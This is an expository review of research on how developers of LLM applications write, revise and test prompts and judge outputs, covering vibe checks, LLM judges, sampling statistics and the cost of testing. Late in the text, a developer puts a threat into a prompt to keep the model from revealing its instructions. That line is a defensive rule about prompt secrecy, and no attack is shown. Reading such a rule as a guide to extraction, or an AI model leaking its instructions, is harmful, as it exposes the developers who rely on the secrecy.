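# How developers of LLM applications revise prompts and judge outputs: interview and observation studies

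## What the studies examine and how they gather evidence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing, from the words so far, how likely each possible next piece is and picking one. Many companies build these models into products that summarise meetings, answer customers or draft documents. Few of the developers of these products train a model themselves. They write instructions (prompts) for an existing model, then judge whether its output is good enough for users. Since 2023, researchers in software engineering and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have interviewed, observed and surveyed these developers to learn how they write prompts and judge outputs.

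### One prompt, from first draft to release

Suppose a developer wants short summaries of customer calls. She types "Summarise this call in five sentences and list anything we promised the customer", pastes in a transcript and reads the result. The prompt is everything she sends to the model, including the transcript. Once the wording seems to work, she saves it as a template, a fixed text with a slot that her software fills with a new transcript after each call. That software, which sends the prompt and displays the reply, is an LLM application. In *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) call an application a "copilot" if it turns a user's typing or clicks into prompts and reworks the model's reply before showing it.

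*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt program" for a prompt that takes variable inputs and runs inside software. One example takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. The study excludes one-off conversations with a chatbot, which is reasonable because judging a prompt program is a different task. Someone who wants a single summary can simply read it, but a developer has to judge a prompt that will run on thousands of inputs she will never look at.

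Outputs can also vary when the input stays the same. Applications often let the model draw the next piece of text at random, favoring likelier pieces, instead of always taking the likeliest. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) describe the two usual controls in *Results-Actionability Gap*. "Temperature" sets how random the draw is, and "top-p" limits it to the most probable pieces whose probabilities together reach p. The developer can therefore run one transcript twice and get two summaries, of which only the first mentions the refund, so one good output is evidence about only one call and one draw.

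She reads a few more summaries. One gives a customer's surname, so she adds a line forbidding surnames and runs the prompt again. Liang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loop in which the developer guesses how the model will behave, writes a prompt based on that guess, and revises both after seeing the output. By the end of the afternoon, the summaries look fine to her and she ships the prompt.

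She could have checked more formally if the model only had to sort calls into "billing", "technical" and "cancellation". Colleagues could label 200 calls by hand, and a few lines of code could count how often the model's labels matched theirs. Their labels would be the ground truth, the answers that everyone accepts as correct. This exact-match scoring doesn't work for summaries. "The customer was charged twice in March and wants a refund" and "Billing complaint: duplicate March charge, refund requested" are both acceptable, but if the first is the answer key, the second scores zero. Adding more model answers to the key helps little, because there is no practical limit to the acceptable wordings. Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit for shared words, but a summary can share most of its words with the key and still be wrong. If "wants a refund" becomes "does not want a refund",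 nearly every word still matches. An engineer who works on medical speech software told van der Maden and colleagues that a single wrong word can negate an entire clinical report.

Readers also disagree, often without any of them being wrong. The account manager wants a summary to include the promises, the support engineer wants the error message, and the company's lawyer wants as few personal details as possible. They could disagree about which of two accurate summaries is better. A researcher on voice systems for cars told Van der Maden and colleagues that, in user tests, technical staff would call a response a bug while the user was delighted with it. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed product teams at Microsoft for *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, and one practitioner named "What is a bug?" as the hardest question of all.

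Without an answer key, developers judge outputs against stated standards, or criteria, such as "names no private person" or "lists every promise made to the customer". A rubric is a written set of criteria with instructions for applying them, which might include whether "we'll look into it" counts as a promise. An assertion is an automatic pass-or-fail check of one criterion. Ordinary code can check that a summary has no more than five sentences, but not easily that it lists every promise, so the developer may write a second prompt that asks a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the first prompt's output.

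Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that drafts checks on outputs, both as code and as judge prompts. A language model proposes criteria and writes several candidate assertions for each. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the candidates that best agree with those marks. Shankar and colleagues note that a judge prompt is as sensitive to small changes of wording as any other prompt, so somebody has to check the judge as well. They also found that grading outputs changes people's criteria, an effect they named criteria drift.

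### Quality, measurement, number and threshold

Say the developer does test her summaries and tells her manager that they are "at 82 per cent, good enough". She has made four decisions to get there:

- The quality she cares about is usefulness to an account manager who missed the call.
- Her measurement is to have three account managers read 50 summaries and mark each one usable or not.
- The number is 41 out of 50.
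- The threshold is 80 per cent, which she chose as the mark for release.

Van der Maden and colleagues draw the same distinctions under the names construct, measurement, metric and criteria. In their illustration, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score (which combines the share of the system's picks that are right with the share of all the right items that it picks) is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion. Shankar and colleagues use "criterion" differently, to mean the standard itself, whether or not a number goes with it. A measurement can also be made without a metric, as when an expert writes an opinion of ten summaries.

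The distinctions are useful when something goes wrong. The account managers in the example missed the calls, so they cannot know what a summary leaves out, and they will mark a fluent summary usable even if it omits a promise. Asking people who were on the call would fix this measurement problem, while raising the threshold to 95 per cent would not. If the measurement is sound but an omitted promise can end in a lawsuit, then 80 per cent is too low. Better measurement cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how much harm the company will accept.

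Practitioners often don't separate these decisions. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Zhou and colleagues in which people who evaluated text-generation systems, when asked about quality goals, talked about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. In what practitioners call a vibe check, a developer reads a handful of outputs and ships based on them, making all four decisions at once without recording any of them.

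### How the researchers gathered evidence

Most of the main studies rely at least partly on semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of topics and follows up on the answers. Parnin and colleagues interviewed each engineer for about 45 minutes and showed them a diagram of the work of building a copilot, which the researchers redrew after every session. The engineers could correct the diagram, but the later ones saw a version based partly on earlier interviews. Interviews are good for finding out which practices exist, what reasons people give for them and what they find hard, but not for measuring how common a practice is. If twelve of nineteen people mention a practice, the other seven may also follow it but not have brought it up.

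Developers may also forget details of their work. Liang and colleagues asked 20 developers about the most recent prompt program each had written and had them open it during the interview if they could, which 17 did. Seeing the prompt should help developers remember why they wrote a sentence, but it is less likely to help them remember how many outputs they read before adding it.

*Observation.* In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task and a researcher watches. Shankar and colleagues gave nine practitioners remote control of a screen running EvalGen and up to 40 minutes to build a set of assertions. The prompt they were testing extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. In this study, EvalGen was a design probe, a prototype that researchers build partly to see what people do with it. A year earlier, in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira,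 Wong and colleagues (2023) used the same method with ten people who were not AI experts. Their probe was BotDesigner. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a funder's profile of one of the researchers, describes it as software for making chatbots from natural-language instructions alone.

Observers can notice things that people would not think to report, such as a grade that someone gives and then takes back. The drawback is that the setting is artificial. Shankar and colleagues supplied the tweet task because the practitioners' own data might have been confidential, so nobody's customers depended on the result. The prototype also shapes what people do, and we don't know how the same nine people would have graded in a spreadsheet. EvalGen's grading screen offered one "good" and one "bad" button for the whole output, and users who thought of a new criterion while grading could not add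 it there.

*The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) separates ways of collecting data, such as interviews, from ways of analysing them, and papers in this field usually report one of each. In thematic analysis, researchers attach short labels to passages of a transcript and group the labels into themes. Two members of van der Maden's team labelled three interviews independently and compared results, and the team then developed its list of labels over four versions. In grounded theory, researchers start the analysis while they are still interviewing and use the emerging explanation to choose whom to interview next. Liang and colleagues were hearing nothing new after interviewing 14 developers, and recruited six more to see whether the pattern held in other settings, including start-ups and open-source projects. They then sent out their conclusions for comment, and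 the nine people who replied generally agreed. Checks of this kind are evidence that the researchers read the transcripts consistently and that the conclusions seem right to developers, but they don't show whether the developers remembered correctly.

*Records of edits.* Researchers can also study the artifacts that developers produce as they work. Lethbridge, Sim and Singer, in *Software Anthropology*, a guide to field studies in software companies, count source code and documentation among these. For prompts, the artifacts are the successive versions in a code repository or a company's prompt-writing tool. A researcher can collect thousands of versions, and they do not depend on anyone's memory or wish to look careful, but the reasons for the edits are mostly missing. In the example, the repository would contain the line about surnames but not the call that led to it or the wordings the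 developer discarded before saving. Many such wordings could be missing, since most of the engineers whom Parnin and colleagues interviewed began writing prompts in scratch environments such as OpenAI's "playground", outside the code base.

Surveys can put the same questions to more people than interviews or observation can reach, so they suit estimating how common a practice is, but the estimate depends on who responds. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft and got 332 responses, 182 of them to the questions about LLMs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents, which are LLM applications that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. They collected 306 responses, largely through events and professional networks, and based their main analysis on the 86 that described systems in live or pilot use. Every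 question was optional, so some of their percentages are based on fewer than 70 answers.

These samples were not random. If they had been, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way with 182 answers and about 12 with 66. No formula corrects for the difference between the fewer than 3 per cent who answered Nahar's email and everyone else. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

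| Study | Published | Design | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues | 2023 | Observation with a design probe | 10 people without AI expertise |
| Parnin and colleagues | 2023 | Interviews with thematic analysis; brainstorming sessions | 26 software engineers, 14 of them at Microsoft |
| Shankar and colleagues | 2024 | Think-aloud study with a design probe | 9 practitioners |
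| Nahar and colleagues | 2024 | Interviews, then a survey | 26 interviewed, 332 survey responses, all at Microsoft |
| Liang and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews with grounded theory | 20 developers |
| Pan and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews and a survey | 20 interviews, 306 survey responses |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | 2026 | Interviews with thematic analysis | 19 practitioners |

The models changed a great deal over these years. BotDesigner ran on GPT-3 and the EvalGen task on GPT-3.5-Turbo, while Pan and colleagues were still collecting data in November 2025. Complaints about a particular model's errors go out of date quickly, but findings about how people decide that a summary is good probably last longer because they depend less on the model.

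### What people report and what they do

Interviews and surveys collect people's accounts of their own behaviour, which can be inaccurate however large the sample. Software engineers told Lethbridge and colleagues in a questionnaire that they spent a lot of time reading documentation, but the researchers hardly saw anyone do it in 40 hours of observation. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) cites a project that monitored almost 2,500 developers in companies over two and a half years. The developers believed they spent half of their working time on testing, but they spent about a quarter.

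People also misjudge the effect of their tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The developers estimated afterwards that the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the measured times were 19 per cent longer with AI.

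That last figure is out of date. METR (2026), which ran the trial, repeated it with newer tools, and the returning developers appeared to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no effect. METR thinks developers probably are faster now but declines to say by how much, because the measurement was unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and AI may help most with those tasks. Studies that measure behaviour therefore also depend on which people and tasks they sample.

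All these comparisons come from ordinary programming, so they don't measure how accurately developers describe their work on prompts. Van der Maden and colleagues list the same worry among the limits of their own interviews, and single out vibe checks as something developers may describe differently from how they do it. If the developer in the example tells an interviewer that she tried her prompt "on a bunch of calls", it is reasonable to believe that she tried it on some and that she thinks this was the right thing to do. An researcher would need to have watched her or have the logs to know whether she tried it on four calls or forty.

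## Watching non-experts write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* describes real people who behaved much like the fictional developer who shipped her summariser after one afternoon. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people who were new to prompting try to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. Each participant had up to an hour and thought aloud while working.

Cooking is a good subject for such a study because almost anyone can tell when a bot has skipped a step or become tiresome. Participants could therefore judge the replies without special knowledge or an answer key.

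### Chat, edit, retry, stop

BotDesigner sent each participant's written instructions and the conversation so far to GPT-3 (specifically text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions). The researchers had also built in two features to help users work carefully. Users could label a bad reply as an error, which recorded what had gone wrong and where. After changing the instructions, they could also test the new version on all their earlier conversations and read the bot's new replies.

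Programmers do the same with ordinary software, because fixing one fault often causes another. They call it regression testing. Suppose the bot leaves out the salt in one conversation and lectures the cook in the next. An instruction to keep every reply to one sentence might stop the lecturing but make the bot leave out other steps too. A user who reran only the second conversation would not discover those new omissions.

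Nobody used the systematic test. The participants worked in a much shorter loop:

1. Chat with the bot until it gives one bad reply.
2. Edit the instructions to deal with that reply.
3. Try again.
4. If the new reply is good, count the problem as solved and move on. If not, edit again.

The ten participants both started and finished repairs quickly. None held more than one or two conversations with the bot before beginning to fix it, so none could know which faults were common and which were flukes. Two needed help to begin.

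The hasty start may also help explain why no one used the test, which reruns old conversations. Rerunning is of little use to someone who has held only one. BotDesigner made it easy to check a new prompt against a collection of conversations, but users first had to build that collection one chat at a time.

### How much one reply shows

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues offer two causes for what they saw, one of which is that people generalise too far from single outputs. In a short summary of the work, Zamfirescu-Pereira notes that people do this after a single success as well as after a single failure.

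One good reply is weak evidence that a prompt works. If a prompt fails on a fixed share of conversations and each trial is independent, a prompt that fails one time in five will still pass a single trial 80 per cent of the time. A tester needs 14 good replies in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in five, because such a prompt has a 5.5 per cent chance of passing 13 trials and a 4.4 per cent chance of passing 14. At the same level of confidence, one good reply rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

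Stopping at the first success also makes it easier to credit an edit that didn't help. Suppose the bot gives a bad reply half the time at some point in the recipe, and no edit changes those odds. The first retry will look like a success half the time, and the chance of at least one success by the third retry is seven in eight. The user then stops and credits the last edit. This could happen even if GPT-3 wasn't choosing its words at random, since any rewording of the instructions could change the reply.

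A bad reply can be stronger evidence than a good one, however. If a company will accept one failure in fifty, a bad reply on the first try is a fair reason to think the prompt isn't ready. It is a poor reason to discard a particular instruction, because an instruction that works 70 per cent of the time will fail a single trial 30 per cent of the time, and the alternative may be worse. The participants' habit of reacting to the first bad reply was therefore a sensible way to find faults but a poor way to decide whether a repair had worked.

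### Expecting a person

The other cause the researchers give is that participants expected the model to take instructions as a person would. One participant, P4, tried to stop the bot from saying something by adding a line that began "Don't say...", but the bot kept saying it. P4 got the desired behaviour only after replacing the line with a positive instruction.

"Don't say this" and "say that instead" mean nearly the same thing to people, but they give a language model different text to continue. The first puts the unwanted words into the prompt, and words that already occur in a text are often more likely to occur again. This would explain P4's trouble, although a single session can't establish it. P4 removed one line and added another, so the improvement could have come from either change or from chance. The anecdote is good evidence that P4 expected a prohibition to work, but much weaker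 evidence about how GPT-3 responded to prohibitions in general.

Participants were reluctant to put sample exchanges into their prompts, even after they had seen this work. Such examples can steer a model like GPT-3 because a program that continues text tends to continue the pattern it has been given. An instructor who asks a human assistant to be encouraging doesn't normally hand over a script, and participants seem to have carried that habit over to the model.

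According to Schmidt Sciences' profile of Qian Yang, who co-wrote the study, people also stay polite to the model and avoid repeating themselves, even when told that repetition helps.

The two causes are partly in tension. If people trusted whatever they had last seen, one success with an example should have persuaded them to use examples, but it didn't. They seem to have generalised more readily from results that matched their idea of how instructions work than from results that didn't. The study didn't test this interpretation, but if it is right, showing people more outputs may not be enough to change how they write prompts when those outputs contradict what they already believe.

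### Was it the people, the model or the setting?

Ten people are too few to support a percentage, and these ten were more technical than the general public. Some were professional programmers, and they too concluded early that their prompts worked, which counts against the idea that a background in software prevents this mistake. Programmers know about regression testing, but the professional prompt developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues normally worked by trial and error.

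The interviewers also stepped in during the sessions, most obviously to help the two participants who couldn't get started, so the sessions weren't the same as an hour of working alone. But this help should have made people more careful, so it doesn't explain why all ten ignored the test. The setting is a more likely explanation. None of them was going to release the cooking bot, and with only an hour and no users to worry about, they had little reason to rerun old conversations.

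Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 was so erratic that anyone would have struggled. In *Herding AI Cats* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wei and colleagues describe their own attempt, as an expert team, to build a cooking bot with BotDesigner. They wanted it to have the charm of Carla Lalli, the host of Bon Appétit's *Back-to-Back Chef* videos.

The experts struggled too. They could often find an instruction that produced a particular behaviour, but its success depended heavily on its wording and position in the prompt. Instructions that worked separately did not always work together. Getting GPT-3 to say that it didn't know something was very hard. The team ended up writing highly prescriptive prompts, which lost much of the flexibility that had made a language model attractive for the job.

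So P4's failed prohibition was not simply a beginner's mistake, and the model caused a good part of the ten participants' trouble. How large a part is unclear, because the evidence is one team's report on one bot, built with the same tool and for the same subject. The report does make the neglected test look more valuable. If a new instruction can upset an old one, checking only the newest problem is a mistake for experts as much as for beginners.

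### When many replies cost little effort

*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that makes running more trials much less tedious than starting a new chat for each one. The user writes a prompt template, lists values for its slots and picks several models, and the tool sends every combination. In the paper's worked example, three commands, four hostile inputs, four models and three replies per query produce 144 replies. The user can read them side by side, score them with a line of code or an LLM judge, and plot the scores.

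The researchers invited 21 people to a lab for 75 minutes each. Most had some background in computing, engineering or science, and eight had worked on an academic project that involved evaluating language models. The participants first chose a model and a prompt for making emails sound more professional, then used the tool to investigate a question of their own. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both far better than the one behind BotDesigner.

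About half of the 21 participants never got beyond what Arawjo and colleagues call "opportunistic exploration", which means sending a few prompts, reading the replies, revising and sending a few more. People with programming experience or an interest in auditing models moved on more quickly to "limited evaluation", where they set up an automatic check and began trying more inputs. The evaluation is limited because the checks are coarse. A user might test whether the output has the right format but not whether it is true.

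Some experienced people got stuck partway. One participant, a self-rated Python expert who had done research on image-generating models, set up a template, a follow-up turn, an automatic check and a chart, and then ran only a single prompt through them. A few others did the same. Arawjo and colleagues think most of them would have added inputs with more time, but suspect that some couldn't picture what a larger test would look like. When writing alternative prompts, 13 of the 21 only varied the one the researchers had given them.

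This suggests that the labour of testing is not the only reason people test so little. Participants had little of that labour left to do, and a researcher was there to help with it, but half of them still relied on a handful of replies. Arawjo and colleagues report that earlier users of PromptMaker, another prompt-writing tool, also found it difficult to evaluate their prompts systematically.

Other observations from the same study suggest that the setting affects how much people test. The few lab participants who brought a real prompt or a spreadsheet of their own data set up an evaluation immediately. Arawjo and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had found ChainForge by themselves, six of whom used its interface for actual work. Those six scored replies, looked at charts and used the results to revise their prompts. Two of them concluded that the models they had tried weren't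 good enough for the task, which they couldn't have learned by stopping at the first success. People who volunteer to talk about a tool are likely to be its more diligent users, so the contrast with the lab is probably exaggerated. Still, it suggests that people test partly because they have real inputs and someone waiting for the result, which the ten people with the cooking bot lacked.

Seeing many replies at once can also correct a first impression without statistical analysis. A graduate student from Indonesia asked several models, in English and then in Indonesian, what share of Indonesian students go to university. The models gave different figures, and GPT-3.5's figure changed with the language. None matched the official statistics she had open in another window. Afterwards she said she had lost trust in AI.

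She had an official figure to compare with, which most people judging open-ended text do not. In the email task, all 21 participants read the same replies from three models and had the same two written criteria. Eight preferred PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. They noticed much the same features but valued them differently. One person praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it because they were too long. Reading more replies reduces the risk of being misled by an unusually good one, but it would not have resolved their disagreement about how long an email should be.

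### What better models changed

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and none of these studies repeats the BotDesigner sessions with a current model, so any comparison is indirect. Much of P4's problem has gone, because today's models usually follow a simple request not to use a phrase. The exact wording or position of a simple instruction also matters far less than it did in *Herding AI Cats*, and writers can often do without sample exchanges. Models' failure to say when they don't know something has been harder to fix.

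*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts had fewer markers of politeness. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the model to infer it, as when someone pastes in an error message without a question. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have revised their idea of how much the model can work out from a short prompt.

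People say "please" to the model less, but that doesn't show they have stopped treating it as a person, because leaving the obvious unsaid is also how people talk to a colleague who knows the job. The samples can't show whether individuals changed their habits or whether different people were sharing conversations by 2025. Leaving things out does little harm in a chat, where the user sees the reply and can correct a wrong guess, but a developer who leaves things out of a template can rarely make that correction.

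Users also don't share an idea of what a good prompt is. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 users of the assistant Copilot, with an average age of 25. Almost all had worked out a strategy for writing prompts, but no strategy dominated and many conflicted. One was to be as descriptive as possible to get a detailed answer. Another was to split a task into several short prompts, in the belief that the model would miss details in a long one. No participant mentioned using guidance from Copilot's supplier, and one described picking up recommended prompts from social media.

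Each of those beliefs may be true for some tasks. But people would also be likely to form contradictory rules if each of them had generalized from a few memorable replies. The interviews didn't trace where each belief came from, so they are consistent with the BotDesigner study's explanation but don't confirm it.

The problem of judging from one output remains, because it comes from sampling and has little to do with the model's ability. A better model fails less often, which helps users but also makes the remaining failures harder to detect. Ruling out a failure rate of one in five took 14 good replies in a row, and ruling out one in fifty takes 149. Someone who stops at the first good reply will also reach it sooner when most replies are good, and a developer who reads a handful of outputs is less likely to see a failure before release.

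### Cases the writer did not think of

Repeated runs help only if they include the inputs that cause problems. A person who tests the cooking bot 149 times as a beginner making noodles will learn nothing about what it tells someone with a nut allergy. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem, citing earlier research in which people without AI expertise edited a prompt with one scenario in mind and didn't check how the edit affected others. The resulting prompt may be too vague for the model to distinguish between situations, or so specific to one that it is useless in others. The edit may also worsen replies that used to be good.

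Botender lets members of an online community write and revise the instructions of a shared bot. When someone proposes a change, the tool generates what Kuo and colleagues call case-based provocations, which are short invented scenarios, each shown with the bot's reply under the proposed instructions. The tool selects them to expose gaps in the wording or disagreements among members. For example, if a member proposes that the bot welcome every newcomer with a joke, a provocation might show it joking with a newcomer who has just written about a death in the family. Members can discuss these cases, vote on them and revise the instructions before the change goes live.

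Botender's provocations address a weakness in BotDesigner's test, which could only rerun conversations the user had already thought of. Participants in an online experiment compared the provocations with test cases from a more generic generator, and found that the provocations revealed more opportunities to improve the bot and had more potential to bring out disagreement. Kuo and colleagues then gave Botender to six communities on the chat platform Discord for five days, and members used it to adapt bots to their own needs and norms.

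These results are encouraging for the tool, but they provide less evidence about how people work without it. Kuo and colleagues started from earlier findings that non-experts focus narrowly, so Botender is not new evidence that the habit persists with newer models. The experiment recorded whether people found the cases useful, but a bot's instructions could still get worse after a discussion that everyone found useful. Even with generated cases, members still have to do the hardest part, which is deciding whether the joke was wrong.

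Another remedy is to teach people to write prompts. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson on first-year engineering students, most of whom were not taking a programming course. The students prompted a language model to write small functions, such as one that removes certain numbers from a list. They saw only sample inputs and outputs and had to describe the rule in words. Automatic test cases checked the model's code.

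The lesson gave students a template for prompts that state the input and output, explain how one turns into the other, and include an example. The BotDesigner participants, by contrast, were reluctant to use examples. The template's emphasis on content fits earlier research on beginners, including *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Tran and colleagues cite for the view that the information in a student's prompt matters more than its vocabulary.

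Tran and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions to either this lesson or one of equal length on reading code, and analysed the results of 55 students. Before the lesson, both groups solved a little under half of eight problems. Afterwards, the prompting group's score rose by 10.8 percentage points, or almost one problem, while the other group's rose by 1.1 points. The estimated advantage was about three quarters of a problem, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to one and a half (p = 0.056). A real benefit is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the test format, since only the prompting group practised on problems of that kind. The researcher who designed the lesson also taught every session.

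Students' confidence rose much more than their skill. They rated how sure they were that they could write effective prompts, judge whether a model's output was correct, and complete programming tasks with its help. These ratings rose by 35.4 percentage points in the prompting group and by 21.9 points in the other group, which had received no instruction in prompting and had barely improved at it. All of these students could at least use automatic test cases to find out when the model's code was wrong. The people improving the cooking bot had to judge its mistakes for themselves, as does anyone who writes a prompt for summaries or advice.

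## Interviews with developers about writing and revising prompts

In early interviews, professional developers said they wrote a prompt, read the reply and tried again, much like the people improving the cooking bot. Developers might have been expected to revise prompts more systematically because they usually have a product to release, which the cooking bot group did not.

For their 2023 copilot study of 26 engineers, Parnin and colleagues looked for people who spent at least 20 hours a week on AI features but had no extensive background in machine learning, so that the group would resemble software engineers in general. Many were therefore learning to write prompts while building a product, and some of their trial and error may have come from inexperience.

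### From the playground to the product

Most of the developers started in playgrounds, which are web pages where a developer types a prompt, adjusts settings such as temperature and reads the reply. One engineer used whichever playground wasn't overloaded that day. Another recalled that the team "just wrote a bunch of crap to see if it worked". This is an easy way to find out whether a model can do a task at all, but it became frustrating once the prompt had to work in all the situations in which customers would use it.

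The next difficulty was getting replies that a program could use. A person can read a reply in any layout, but a program has to find where each part begins and ends. Engineers often asked for JSON, a standard format for labelled data, and gave the model a schema that listed the permitted responses. This sometimes worked, but at other times the model made up objects that didn't fit the schema, and the engineers had to decide how their software should handle them.

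One team wanted the model to propose the files and folders for a new programming project. The engineers spent a long time trying to make it return a structured list of objects. They noticed that a model asked for a file structure tends to draw a tree in plain characters, with the contents of each folder indented below its name, so they shipped code that read the tree instead. The engineer who described this thought that pushing a model away from the format it tends to produce causes more errors.

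That fix is now outdated. One of the developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed in 2024 already mentioned a setting that made GPT-3.5 reply in JSON. Changing the rest of the software to suit the model is a more general habit. Five of Liang's interviewees similarly changed their requirements, adding features after they saw what a model could do.

Prompts also grew, and Parnin's engineers came to think it was a mistake to do too much with one prompt. They split their prompts into instructions, examples and templates, which the software assembled for each request. One team ended up with a library of these pieces. When a reply was bad, a developer first had to work out what text the model had received by searching the logs and tracing the final prompt back to its template and each step that had filled it in. The engineers kept the prompt pieces in version control, which programmers use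 to store successive versions of their code, but they had nothing that tracked how well each version performed.

### Ten runs and a pass mark

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Almost every test that involves a language model is flaky. One engineer in Parnin's study ran each test ten times and counted it as passed if seven runs succeeded.

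This is much better than reading one reply, but it is still rough. If the runs are independent, a prompt that handles an input correctly half the time will pass 17 per cent of the time, and one that handles it correctly 80 per cent of the time will fail 12 per cent of the time. A team with 100 inputs that its prompt handles correctly 80 per cent of the time would see about 12 failures each time it ran the tests, mostly on different inputs, even if it had changed nothing.

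The pass mark is also ambiguous. A test for particular wording will reject some good replies, and a lenient pass mark makes up for that. But if the test is accurate, a prompt that scores seven out of ten may be giving bad replies to three users in ten. We don't know which the engineer had in mind. Some engineers avoided the problem by testing mainly the structure of a reply, such as whether its code had been cut off. Others kept spreadsheets of hundreds of inputs with several outputs each, which they had to update by hand whenever the prompt or the model changed.

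Cost limited all of this testing. One engineer estimated that each test cost one or two cents. At that rate, running 300 inputs ten times each would cost $30 to $60. That is a small expense before a release, but someone who reran the full set after each of 20 edits in an afternoon would spend $600 to $1,200. Another engineer had to give up automating the tests because of the cost and ran a small set by hand after large changes. A third suspended testing because it was interfering with the service that customers were using. The non-experts who stopped at the first good reply did not face these constraints, but professionals who rely on a handful of outputs may sometimes do so to save money rather than out of overconfidence.

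The engineers still did not know what score was good enough. One team gave outputs letter grades and averaged them. Parnin and colleagues also held two brainstorming sessions, with three engineers in one and four in the other. Most of these engineers did not want to learn about research scores such as BLEU. They preferred a simple percentage based on users' thumbs up or down, and one said that any measure other than whether a user finds the product useful is an approximation.

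### What developers believe about a model

The 20 developers in Liang's study had written a median of ten prompt programs, and one had written more than 100. Several worked in AI research. These developers also described their work as trial and error, which suggests that it isn't only a beginner's habit. Eleven said they were not always confident that they understood how the model would behave. One had never been confident of predicting its behavior and didn't expect to be.

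All 20 interviewees formed their beliefs by watching what the model did. Thirteen mentioned reading individual outputs, 11 mentioned looking at scores, and some did both. They also used suppliers' guides, research papers and advice from colleagues, though six doubted that such advice had improved their prompts.

The resulting beliefs sometimes contradicted each other. Nine developers put sample inputs and outputs into their prompts to get better results. Three thought examples made the model stick too closely to them, and one of these three had seen the output become repetitive. Both views could be right, since the tasks differed. The nine developers' belief that examples help is weaker evidence than direct comparisons would be. A developer could settle the question for one task by running the prompt with and without examples on the same inputs, then asking someone to compare the outputs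 without knowing which were which.

Some of developers' beliefs about what works in a prompt are easier to check than others. One developer asked for explanations of code that a sixth grader could follow, and they came out too long. They became shorter after the developer added that sixth graders don't like reading. The change in length is easy to see, but only repeated runs would show that the new sentence caused it. Another developer wrote a mild threat into a prompt, telling the model that revealing its instructions would damage people's careers. It is much harder to know whether that worked, because even if the prompt never leaks, the reason may be that no determined user has tried to extract it.

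When something went wrong, six developers described shotgun debugging, which means making more or less random changes until the fault disappears. Others changed one small thing at a time. Five had the model explain its own output, and one said this made it possible to reason about the model. Liang and colleagues note that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers can still use them to get ideas for what to try next, but they have to test those ideas.

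### Where the comparison with programming fails

Prompt programs resemble ordinary programs in how developers work on them. Developers divide a large prompt into parts with separate purposes, test the parts alone and together, keep old versions, and review one another's changes.

A prompt differs from ordinary software in that it both states a requirement and is supposed to meet it. For software, a document might require that summaries leave out surnames, and separate code would remove them. If a surname gets through, a programmer can pause the program at a chosen line and see what happened there. In a prompt, the sentence forbidding surnames is the only thing that keeps them out. If the model doesn't follow it, the cause could be that sentence, another one that conflicts with it, the transcript or chance. The prompt may also be missing a requirement. One developer estimated that they knew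 about 20 per cent of the requirements at the start and learned the rest by watching outputs.

Work on prompts is also hard to divide among colleagues. One developer said that two changes that worked very well separately could merge into "a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". She hurried to submit her changes before her colleague did, because whoever submitted second had to make the two fit together. When another developer's team moved to a slightly newer version of its model, the change "broke almost everything".

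These are differences of degree, since ordinary programs also have flaky tests and parts that interfere with each other. But a programmer with enough time can usually trace such a fault to its source by reading and running the code, while a prompt writer has to infer the cause from outputs and needs many of them to tell a small effect from chance.

### Deciding that a prompt is finished

The developers Liang interviewed did not share a rule for when to stop revising a prompt. One, who had built a voice memo summariser, talked into a phone for ten minutes and checked whether the summary made sense. Another started with three or four examples and increased this to 50 to 100 once a proper test was in place. If all 50 cases pass, the failure rate for similar inputs is probably below 6 per cent. A third developer was not very confident and could point only to improved scores.

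One developer noticed that prompts changed a lot in the first rounds and less and less afterwards, and took this to mean that the prompt had matured. Shrinking changes are a reasonable sign that more edits of the same kind won't help much, but they are weaker evidence that the prompt is good, because a prompt can stop improving while it still fails one time in ten. Edits had also stopped helping the developer who gave up on a model after 30 attempts.

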